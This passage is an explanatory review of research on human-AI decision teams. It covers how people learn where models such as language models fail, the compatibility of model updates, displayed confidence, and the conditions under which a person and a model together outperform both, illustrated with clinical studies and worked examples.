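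The same researchers analysed data from an experiment in which people tried to identify deepfakes, fake videos made with AI. They considered all the useful information in the videos' main features, people's judgements and the AI's predictions, and calculated how much of it each kind of decision captured. The AI's predictions captured about 65% and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final decisions captured only about 30%. People could have made better use of flickering faces, a clue that would have improved their judgements more than the AI's.

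## What else teaches people where a model fails?

People can learn a model's weak spots without any explanation, by working with it and finding out when it was wrong. In the Vicki study, workers who got this feedback predicted failures much better than workers who got none. But some models' errors are easier to learn than others'.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study what helps people learn where a model fails. Online workers checked objects on an assembly line with a fictional AI called Marvin, which labelled each object as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always found the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a label therefore made sense only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so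 neither prior knowledge nor practice could help players recognise a defect. Players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong.

### Simple and consistent errors

In the basic version, Marvin's errors followed a fixed rule. For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, she seems to have generalised, and from about the 45th round she rejected small circles of any colour. Her early rule was too narrow, but a player can also settle on one that is too broad, such as doubting every small object, and reject correct answers.

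Players earned more when a single description, such as red squares, covered all the errors than when there were two separate kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules. But with the number of features held constant, players did better when the description had more conditions, which the researchers thought was because the errors were more specific.

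Real models rarely fail on every case of one kind and succeed on all the others, so Bansal and colleagues also tested less regular errors. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, players still learned when to accept its labels, though with more difficulty. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, players barely improved, and only about half made the best choice at any stage.

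The payments may have contributed to this last result. Outside the rule, accepting a label now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, down from 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there. Even a player who understood the rule perfectly therefore had little reason to accept. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which may make error boundaries look easier to learn than they are for most people.

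### When an update moves the errors

What people have learned about a model can stop being true when the model is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model's predictions for them.

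They measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both the old and the new model get right) / (cases that the old model gets right).

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose Marvin gets 80 of 100 objects right, and a player knows exactly which ones. She accepts those 80 labels and earns 320 cents. An update then corrects 15 of the 20 errors but introduces 10 new ones, so Marvin now gets 85 right and C is 70/80, or 0.875. If she keeps accepting labels for the same 80 objects, she gains 280 cents and loses 160, so her earnings fall from 320 cents to 120 even though Marvin is more accurate.

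The researchers tested this in a 150-round game. An update after the 75th round raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players whose update introduced new errors did worse than players who got no update, because they had to learn a new rule. An update without new errors improved players' results.

Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second version of each classifier ranked cases better by a standard measure, but compatibility, the share of the first version's right answers that the second also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest figure doesn't show that a more accurate model broke 60% of the old one's right answers, because better ranking doesn't always mean higher accuracy. An update that breaks 60% of the old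 model's right answers can be more accurate only if the old model was right less than 62.5% of the time.

To reduce the problem, they penalized the new model during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. This let developers make an update considerably more compatible without losing much performance. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the penalty to individual users, whose experiences with the old model differ. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users.

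### Can people learn a language model's errors?

People use language models for far more varied tasks than sorting coloured shapes. Nobody can try every kind of question on a model, so people have to guess from a few answers how it will do on other questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such guesses, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

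For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they followed patterns that a small language model, BERT, could learn. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

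Language models often don't perform as people predict from their earlier answers, even though people's way of generalising seems reasonable. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out who was playing where after some footballers swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

A more capable model can be worse in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and so get no wrong answers from it. If she concludes that the second can do all of mathematics, she will get wrong answers whenever she asks about single-variable calculus.

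To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. α is 1 for someone who would use a model only when at least 50% sure it is right, and 99 for someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the maximum was 1.

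| Model | Score for a user who needs to be 50% sure | Score for a user who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 did best of eight models in the first column and worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the differences in the second column are tiny. With α at 99, the score is roughly how much people doubt a model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. That was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 500 pairs. The study also used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a single answer. So the safer conclusion is that people were about as bad at doubting GPT-4's errors as those of a much weaker model.

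One obvious rule of thumb is that a model will fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this rule on 32 models from 2020 to 2023 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The tasks included sums, anagrams, and geography and science questions. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail on it.

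The rule was partly right. In almost every case, models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but they also got easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

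The newer models also gave people less warning. When older models couldn't answer, they often gave an evasive or irrelevant reply, while newer ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers rarely accepted wrong ones for easy sums and for many anagrams, which are simple to verify. On the other tasks, people didn't reliably catch errors at any level of difficulty.

These models are now old, and the study excluded models that used tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common the failures are.

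Evidence is mixed on whether people can learn where more recent models fail. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models got nearly all the questions right, and they made identical errors on the hardest ones. The errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved science that is still changing. A user could learn these two categories, and that knowledge might carry over to a different model. But *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* ran twelve models three times each on the same task, and several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. Someone who had seen only the flawless run would have had no reason to expect the failure.

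In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how people react to errors on easy tasks. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

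People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were similar whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents; p = 0.16). People may still have noticed the pattern, because someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave her average bid unchanged. The study measured how much people wanted to use the tool, and its main comparison can't show whether they knew where it would fail.

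Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors as long as they can clearly foresee where they will occur. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people easily know when to use one.

### Teaching with examples and descriptions

Learning from experience is slow, and each mistake along the way may do harm. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to speed it up by choosing questions for people to practice on before they start work. A person answers a question with the AI's help, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and sees what similar questions have in common. She then writes down a lesson about when to trust the AI.

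To choose the questions, the researchers used a simple model of how people learn. It assumes that a person who meets a new question recalls similar ones from her training and applies their lessons. If nothing similar comes to mind, she relies on her prior habits, such as asking the AI when she is unsure of her own answer. The method proceeds as follows:

1. For each question in a collection, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
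2. Find the question, and the range of similar questions around it, whose lesson would most reduce the simulated person's errors.
3. Require that a set share of the questions in that range call for the same decision, so that the lesson is consistent.
4. Add the question to the lesson plan and repeat.

Like Yang's Bayesian Teaching, this method picks examples for a simulated learner, but it teaches people when to rely on the AI and not just what the AI will answer.

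In a test on questions about written passages, around half of the online workers who took the training correctly identified where the AI made its errors, and those workers' performance improved. This is encouraging, but they may also have been more careful than the others, or better at the task, to begin with.

Simply telling people where a model fails may be easier. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose that written descriptions of a model's behaviour should help users act, be short and easy to remember, and cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. To help users act, a description should tell them when to distrust the model and what to do instead. For the husky classifier, "It often labels a husky in snow as a wolf" does both, while "It is less accurate in winter scenes" only tells them when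 to distrust it.

In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues automated the discovery of these patterns in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their method finds groups of similar cases on which people and the AI perform differently. A language model then describes each group and refines the description by comparing it with similar cases outside the group.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, report that this training made people more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when GPT-3.5-turbo helped them with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They investigated why the results differed.

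### Which failures are worth teaching?

One possible reason is that the language model's errors had no pattern. To check this, Stringham and colleagues defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The groups in this invented example may overlap.

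| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that take several steps | 180 | 520 | 90% | 0.35 | 26% |
| Probability questions | 60 | 30 | 30% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Questions about Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.0 | 80% |

A warning about questions with several steps would cover nearly all the errors, but it would make people doubt more than 500 right answers. The warning about Roman numerals is reliable but would rarely matter. The probability warning is probably the most useful of the three.

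These measures correspond to those used for a person's own judgements. If she doubts exactly the questions in a group, her hit rate equals the group's coverage and her precision is r / (1 + r), where r is the error ratio.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time. Two health subjects in MMLU met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. Every mathematics subject met it, so the simplest advice would have been not to use the model for mathematics. On a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors, so a user who learned it would have no warning of the rest.

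The threshold also shows why good advice may not improve people's answers. At an error ratio of 0.5, someone who stops using the model on a group of questions gives up two right answers for every wrong one she avoids. She gains only if she can answer more than two-thirds of those questions herself. In general, her accuracy has to be above 1/(1 + r). Many people can't reach that accuracy on exam questions in an unfamiliar subject, even if they know that the model is unreliable there.

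### Finding the patterns automatically

Poor descriptions from the automatic method may also explain the failure. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on the groups they had already identified. A language model rated how well each method's best description matched each known group, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. On one set of descriptions, the model's ratings agreed closely with a person's.

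The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions that the model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its average scores varied between tests but were often close to 4, a score that usually means the description is detailed enough to teach. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. For abstract algebra, the simple method described questions about advanced structures such as "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups". The 2023 method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to most of the exam.

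In this comparison, a method scores higher for finding known patterns but doesn't lose points for producing false ones, so it could score well and still produce several rules that would mislead people.

### The study with 20 people

The earlier experiment measured how accurately people answered questions with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was the wrong measure, because people might have learned when to avoid the AI without being able to answer the questions themselves. They therefore repeated the training and asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

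Twenty people judged 20 exam questions, learned about GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of them improved (p = 0.0009). The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

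Participants were taught the descriptions that the 2023 method had produced. If those descriptions could improve people's judgement this much, poor descriptions can't be the whole reason people's answers hadn't improved in the earlier experiment. The change of measure seems to matter more.

But the study has serious weaknesses. It had no control group, so some of the gain might have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in the researchers' field and their friends, who may have tried harder than strangers would. The researchers first tried online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they believed only two of six pilot participants had understood the task.

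The results by subject raise further doubts.

| Type of question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Matching none of the taught descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People got worse on four subjects, apparently because they applied a description too widely. They had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology and seem to have assumed this included moral dilemmas, where it was likely to fail. They also seem to have applied a warning about calculations to statistics and machine learning, where the model was likely to succeed.

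The second row is a bigger problem. The researchers included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and people apparently got credit for recognising this. Nobody could have done so before learning the descriptions, which would explain the 0% score. If these were five of the 20 questions and counted as much as the others, a rise from 0% to 63% would add about 16 percentage points to the average score. The whole improvement was between 11 and 20 points, so these questions could account for most of it.

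The paper's account of the test screen also suggests that an answer counted as correct if it followed from the training. If so, a person could score well by remembering the guidelines, whether or not the model failed on that question. The study shows that people can learn such guidelines in about an hour and apply some of them, but it is much weaker evidence that they became better at foreseeing real errors.

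### Displayed confidence

A system can also show its confidence in each answer. The user doesn't have to remember any rules, and after an update the new model can display its own confidence.

For this to work, the numbers have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. The confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and shows 80% beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use the number to tell which answers are wrong.

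When a model's confidence is informative about its failures, showing it can help people more than many explanations do. Confidence helped people judge spoken search results in González's experiment, though a sentence of evidence helped further. In Nguyen's study of image classifiers, heat maps added little to the help that confidence gave. Confidence didn't help in the Vicki study, where the five numbers displayed contained little information about failure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy studied confidence and explanations together in 2020, and Stringham and colleagues cite their work among studies in which people struggled to predict an AI's errors.

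Confidence is harder to use as a guide with language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can damage a model's calibration, and that some systems don't reveal their confidence at all. They suggest using human ideas of difficulty as a rough substitute in those cases. A model's own description of its confidence may be no more reliable. In the self-explanation study, confident answers were no more likely to be correct than less confident ones. Bansal and colleagues add that people often misinterpret even sound probabilities.

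A model's confidence score also usually comes with its answer, so it helps people detect an error but not foresee one. A doctor who knows that a model is unreliable for elderly patients can decide not to consult it about them. If she has only a confidence score, she has to consult the model before she can judge whether to rely on it.

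## When can a person and a model together beat both?

Someone who knows where a model tends to fail can correct its mistakes, but she may also overrule it when it is right. A person and a model show complementarity when the corrections outweigh the damage, so that the two together are more accurate than either alone:

A_team > max(A_person, A_model).

Here A_person is the person's accuracy without help, A_model is the model's accuracy, and A_team is the accuracy of the person's final decisions after she sees the model's answers. A model can help a person without the team beating both. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 76% to 77% with help from a model that is right 80% of the time, her patients would still be better off with the model's answers alone.

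### Overrides and switches

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi derive the exact condition under which a person and a model together beat both, for decisions with two possible answers. When a person answers, sees the model's answer and then makes a final decision, that decision can be better or worse than at least one of the first two answers in six ways.

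| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Final decision | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | O⁺ (right override) |
| wrong | right | wrong | O⁻ (wrong override) |
| wrong | right | right | S⁺ (right switch) |
| right | wrong | wrong | S⁻ (wrong switch) |
| wrong | wrong | right | J⁺ |
| right | right | wrong | J⁻ |

In an override, the person keeps her answer when the model's is different. In a switch, she replaces her answer with the model's. In the last two rows, she drops an answer that matched the model's.

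1. The team gains on the model through right overrides and J⁺ cases, and loses to it through wrong overrides and J⁻ cases. So A_team − A_model = (O⁺ − O⁻) + (J⁺ − J⁻).
2. By the same reasoning, A_team − A_person = (S⁺ − S⁻) + (J⁺ − J⁻).
3. The team beats both exactly when both of these differences are above zero.
4. If she never drops an answer that she and the model share, J⁺ and J⁻ are zero. The team then beats the model exactly when O⁺ is larger than O⁻, which means that more than half of her overrides are right.
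5. If the model is the more accurate party, a team that beats the model also beats the person, so step 4 is the only condition. If the person is more accurate, the only condition is that more than half of her switches are right.

The condition on overrides is hard to meet when the model is more accurate than the person, because the model is then right in most of their disagreements. If she always kept her own answer, most of her overrides would be wrong. To meet the condition, she has to pick out the disagreements in which she is right.

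### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides: right / wrong | Switches: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
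| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

When the radiologists overrode the AI on the knee scans, they corrected 202 wrong answers but changed 238 right ones to wrong, a net loss of 36. They lost another ten by changing 12 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, 11 of which had been right. In total, they made 46 fewer right decisions than the AI out of 1,548.

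The doctors were more accurate than the AI on the colorectal videos, so the switches they made from their own first answers mattered most. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, a net gain of 287 right decisions. They also dropped 245 wrong answers and 173 right ones that the AI agreed with, which added 72. Together, these changes gave them 359 more right decisions out of 10,580 than they had made alone. Beating the AI was easier, because the doctors were right nearly four-fifths of the time when they overrode it.

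The team did worse than the AI alone in all four studies in which the AI was the more accurate party. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in those studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. This counts against their suggested explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Radiologists reading knee scans overruled the AI readily enough but could hardly tell when they should. They kept their own answer 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

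These are not controlled experiments, and in five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI. The two studies that used a real AI, on colorectal videos and spinal X-rays, were both successes, but two studies are too few to show that using a real AI made a difference.

### Why better models leave less room

A person who spots errors equally well in two models can still help one and harm the other. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and she flags 60% of each model's errors and 5% of its right answers, then overrides every answer she flags.

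| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected, per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 88% |
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 91.5% |
| 98% | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 94.3% |

If the model's accuracy is a, her hit rate is h and her false alarm rate is f, she changes the accuracy by h(1 − a) − fa. She improves it only when a is below h / (h + f), about 92% here. To improve the 98% model with the same hit rate, she would have to doubt fewer than about one in 80 of its correct answers.

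A sensible person would become more reluctant to override as the model improved. But under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, even the best threshold would bring her only to about 98.1% with the stronger model, unless she also became better at telling errors from right answers. The example also assumes that errors stay equally easy to spot, but they could become harder to spot if developers fix the obvious ones first.

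*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how people combine information. The model assumes that people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might suspect a disease because of a blood test, then become more confident when the AI predicts the same disease. If the AI's prediction relied on the same test, she would be counting that evidence twice.

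The effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information the person already has. With little overlap, the person and the AI together do best at first, and later the AI does best alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one lets the team outperform both the person and the AI, and a still better one does best alone. With high overlap, the team is never the best option. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if people don't get better at using its advice. This conclusion follows from the assumptions and is not an experimental finding. To change this outcome, people would need to learn which parts of the advice are new to them.

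### Errors that don't coincide

A person can correct a model only on cases that she gets right and it gets wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate this with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but only five of these are the same cases. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would make five mistakes, compared with the AI's 13. If the person had failed on every case that the AI got wrong, picking between their answers could not have improved on the AI.

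Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far people's errors overlap with those of image classifiers. They took 1,200 pictures of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and made a version of each at four levels of distortion. Five neural networks and 145 people labelled the resulting 4,800 images, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. For some pictures, all six people who saw them recognised the object with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks did. Other pictures were easy for the networks, but almost no one recognised them.

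The researchers estimated that a person's and a network's confidence in each label had a correlation of around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 for two people or two networks. For a person, a second opinion from a network was therefore more independent than one from another person, and could be more useful even when the network was less accurate.

Nobody in this study saw the networks' advice. A statistical procedure combined the people's and networks' answers afterwards, so the results show how much could be gained by combining them, not what people would have achieved with the advice. The procedure relied heavily on confidence. On the most distorted pictures, its accuracy was 63.6% when it used only the labels and 72.2% when it also used the person's and the network's confidence. The labels alone provided little basis for choosing between the two when they disagreed.

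A team of one person and one network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. A team is usually called complementary if it beats each of its members working alone. That is an easier test, so a team can pass it with a wider gap in accuracy between its members. Still, a much weaker member can correct the other in fewer cases.

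Language models also make some errors that people don't. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians named it in a substantial share of those cases.

In forecasting, the errors seem to overlap much more. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know how good a model is, as often happens with a new model or a new kind of question. If she knew exactly how its forecasts related to hers and to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of improving on her own forecasts only if

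γ < δN.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If the model tends to err in the opposite direction from her, γ is negative and she can safely give its forecasts some weight. If they tend to err in the same direction, she can do so only if the model is good enough or her own forecasts are noisy enough.

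Byun and Wilder found that GPT-5's errors correlated with people's errors at 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and at 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried different prompts, including one that told the model to argue against the obvious view. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and that one reduced the combined error only slightly.

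The figure of 0.96 may overstate how alike the reasoning was. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasters who both say "about 50%" will both be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, even if they reasoned differently. The condition is also about improving on the person alone, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that she will beat the model too.

### Different information and different abilities

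According to Hemmer and colleagues, a person and a model may err on different cases because one has information that the other lacks or because one is better at using the same information. They tested each cause in an experiment.

In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. The AI used each house's address, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants saw only these facts, while others also saw a photograph of each house.

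| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only people with photographs did significantly better than the AI. The photographs increased how much they could improve on the AI, and they also achieved a larger share of that possible improvement. Always choosing the better of the two estimates would have reduced the AI's average error by about $62,000, and they achieved 45% of that. Without photographs, the possible reduction was about $43,000, and people achieved 34%. Both groups lost much of this gain by making other estimates worse. The study used only 15 houses, so the size of the benefit might differ for other houses.

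The second experiment used 15 distorted pictures from the collection of Steyvers and colleagues. The researchers trained one AI in the ordinary way and another to do well on pictures that people find hard. The two AIs were equally accurate, each misclassifying four of the 15 pictures (27%). The 144 participants misclassified about 30% on their own, 24.7% with the ordinary AI's help, and 14.6% with the other AI's help.

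This shows clearly that an AI's accuracy doesn't determine how much it can help. It is weaker evidence for the training method, because the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two AIs would be equally accurate and make different errors. On the full set of test pictures, the specially trained AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%.

Neither experiment gave participants an explanation of how the AI had reached its answers, yet both produced teams that did better than the person alone and the AI alone. Participants could succeed by knowing something about the right answer, even if they couldn't foresee where the AI would fail.

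### What no rule can guarantee

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove several limits on complementarity. They divide cases into types and assume that, for each type, the team's average error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is then impossible if

- the person and the algorithm each have the same average error on every type of case,
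- one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or
- the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every type.

To illustrate what can work, they describe a doctor who rates the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common types of patient.

| Type of patient | Doctor's average error | Algorithm's average error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
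| First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

When the algorithm is the better party on average, the general condition is

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, a − h).

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on a given type of case, and w is the weight on the person. The left side is the error added by giving weight to whichever of the two is worse on average. The right side measures how well the person shifts weight towards herself where the algorithm does badly compared with her. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the team beats both. If the weights stayed the same but the doctor's errors were 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the average errors would be unchanged but the right side would fall to 0.1. The team would then do worse than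 the algorithm alone.

For the second type of patient, the error rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that a complementary team can never improve on the person alone for every type of case. For every type to improve, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on all of them, and then the person would have nothing to add. This uneven effect could be unfair if the types correspond to groups such as men and women.

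On some tasks, a person and a model can do better by combining their answers than by choosing one of them. If a person guesses that a 40-year-old man is 30 and a model guesses 50, the average is exactly right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) shows that combining numerical estimates can beat a benchmark that takes the better party's answer in every case, which is impossible when the final answer must be one of the two.

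Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a different limit for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the person and the model each state a perfectly calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision. If the rule is at least as accurate as the weaker party in every situation, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. The theorem applies even to rules that use both parties' confidence in each case, so it is stronger than the description in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which mentions only rules based on overall accuracy.

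An invented example with 100 cases shows how a reasonable rule can fail.

| Cases | Person's probability of "yes" | Model's probability of "yes" | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | all yes |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 yes, 25 no |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | all no |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | all no |

Each party is perfectly calibrated and right on 75 cases. Following whoever is more confident means answering "yes" in all 20 disagreements, which gets only 65 cases right overall. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. But someone who had learned from past cases that the answer is "no" whenever the two disagree would get 85 right and beat both. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independent predictions or records of how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth.

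The exception for certainty suggests a modest role for the person, who could follow the model unless she is sure it has made an obvious mistake. An explanation could help if it made some mistakes unmistakable, as when a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but good confidence scores can still help in practice. In an experiment from *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but some AIs had confidence scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones. People who worked with the AIs that had better scores were more likely to outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone. An increase of 0.1 in the AUC of an AI's confidence went with an extra gain of about two percentage points.

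### Letting an algorithm decide who answers

Developers can train an algorithm to send each case to either a person or a model, an approach researchers call learning to defer. The algorithm learns from past cases which kinds the person handles better, so the person doesn't have to foresee the model's errors. The algorithm needs the kind of joint records that Peng and colleagues describe, and it can send cases to the wrong one if the model or the people change.

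A simpler version sends people the cases on which the model has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this method selected 122 questions, and the model was wrong on 76 of them, so the method did find questions on which the model was weak. But people still needed to answer those questions well. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could easily be chance.

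*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors became more like the model's when they had its help. It also found much room to improve on the model, but none of the methods it tested for combining the answers reliably identified when the person's judgement was better. Asking people to answer before they see any advice would at least keep a record of their independent judgement.

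### Is beating both the right goal?

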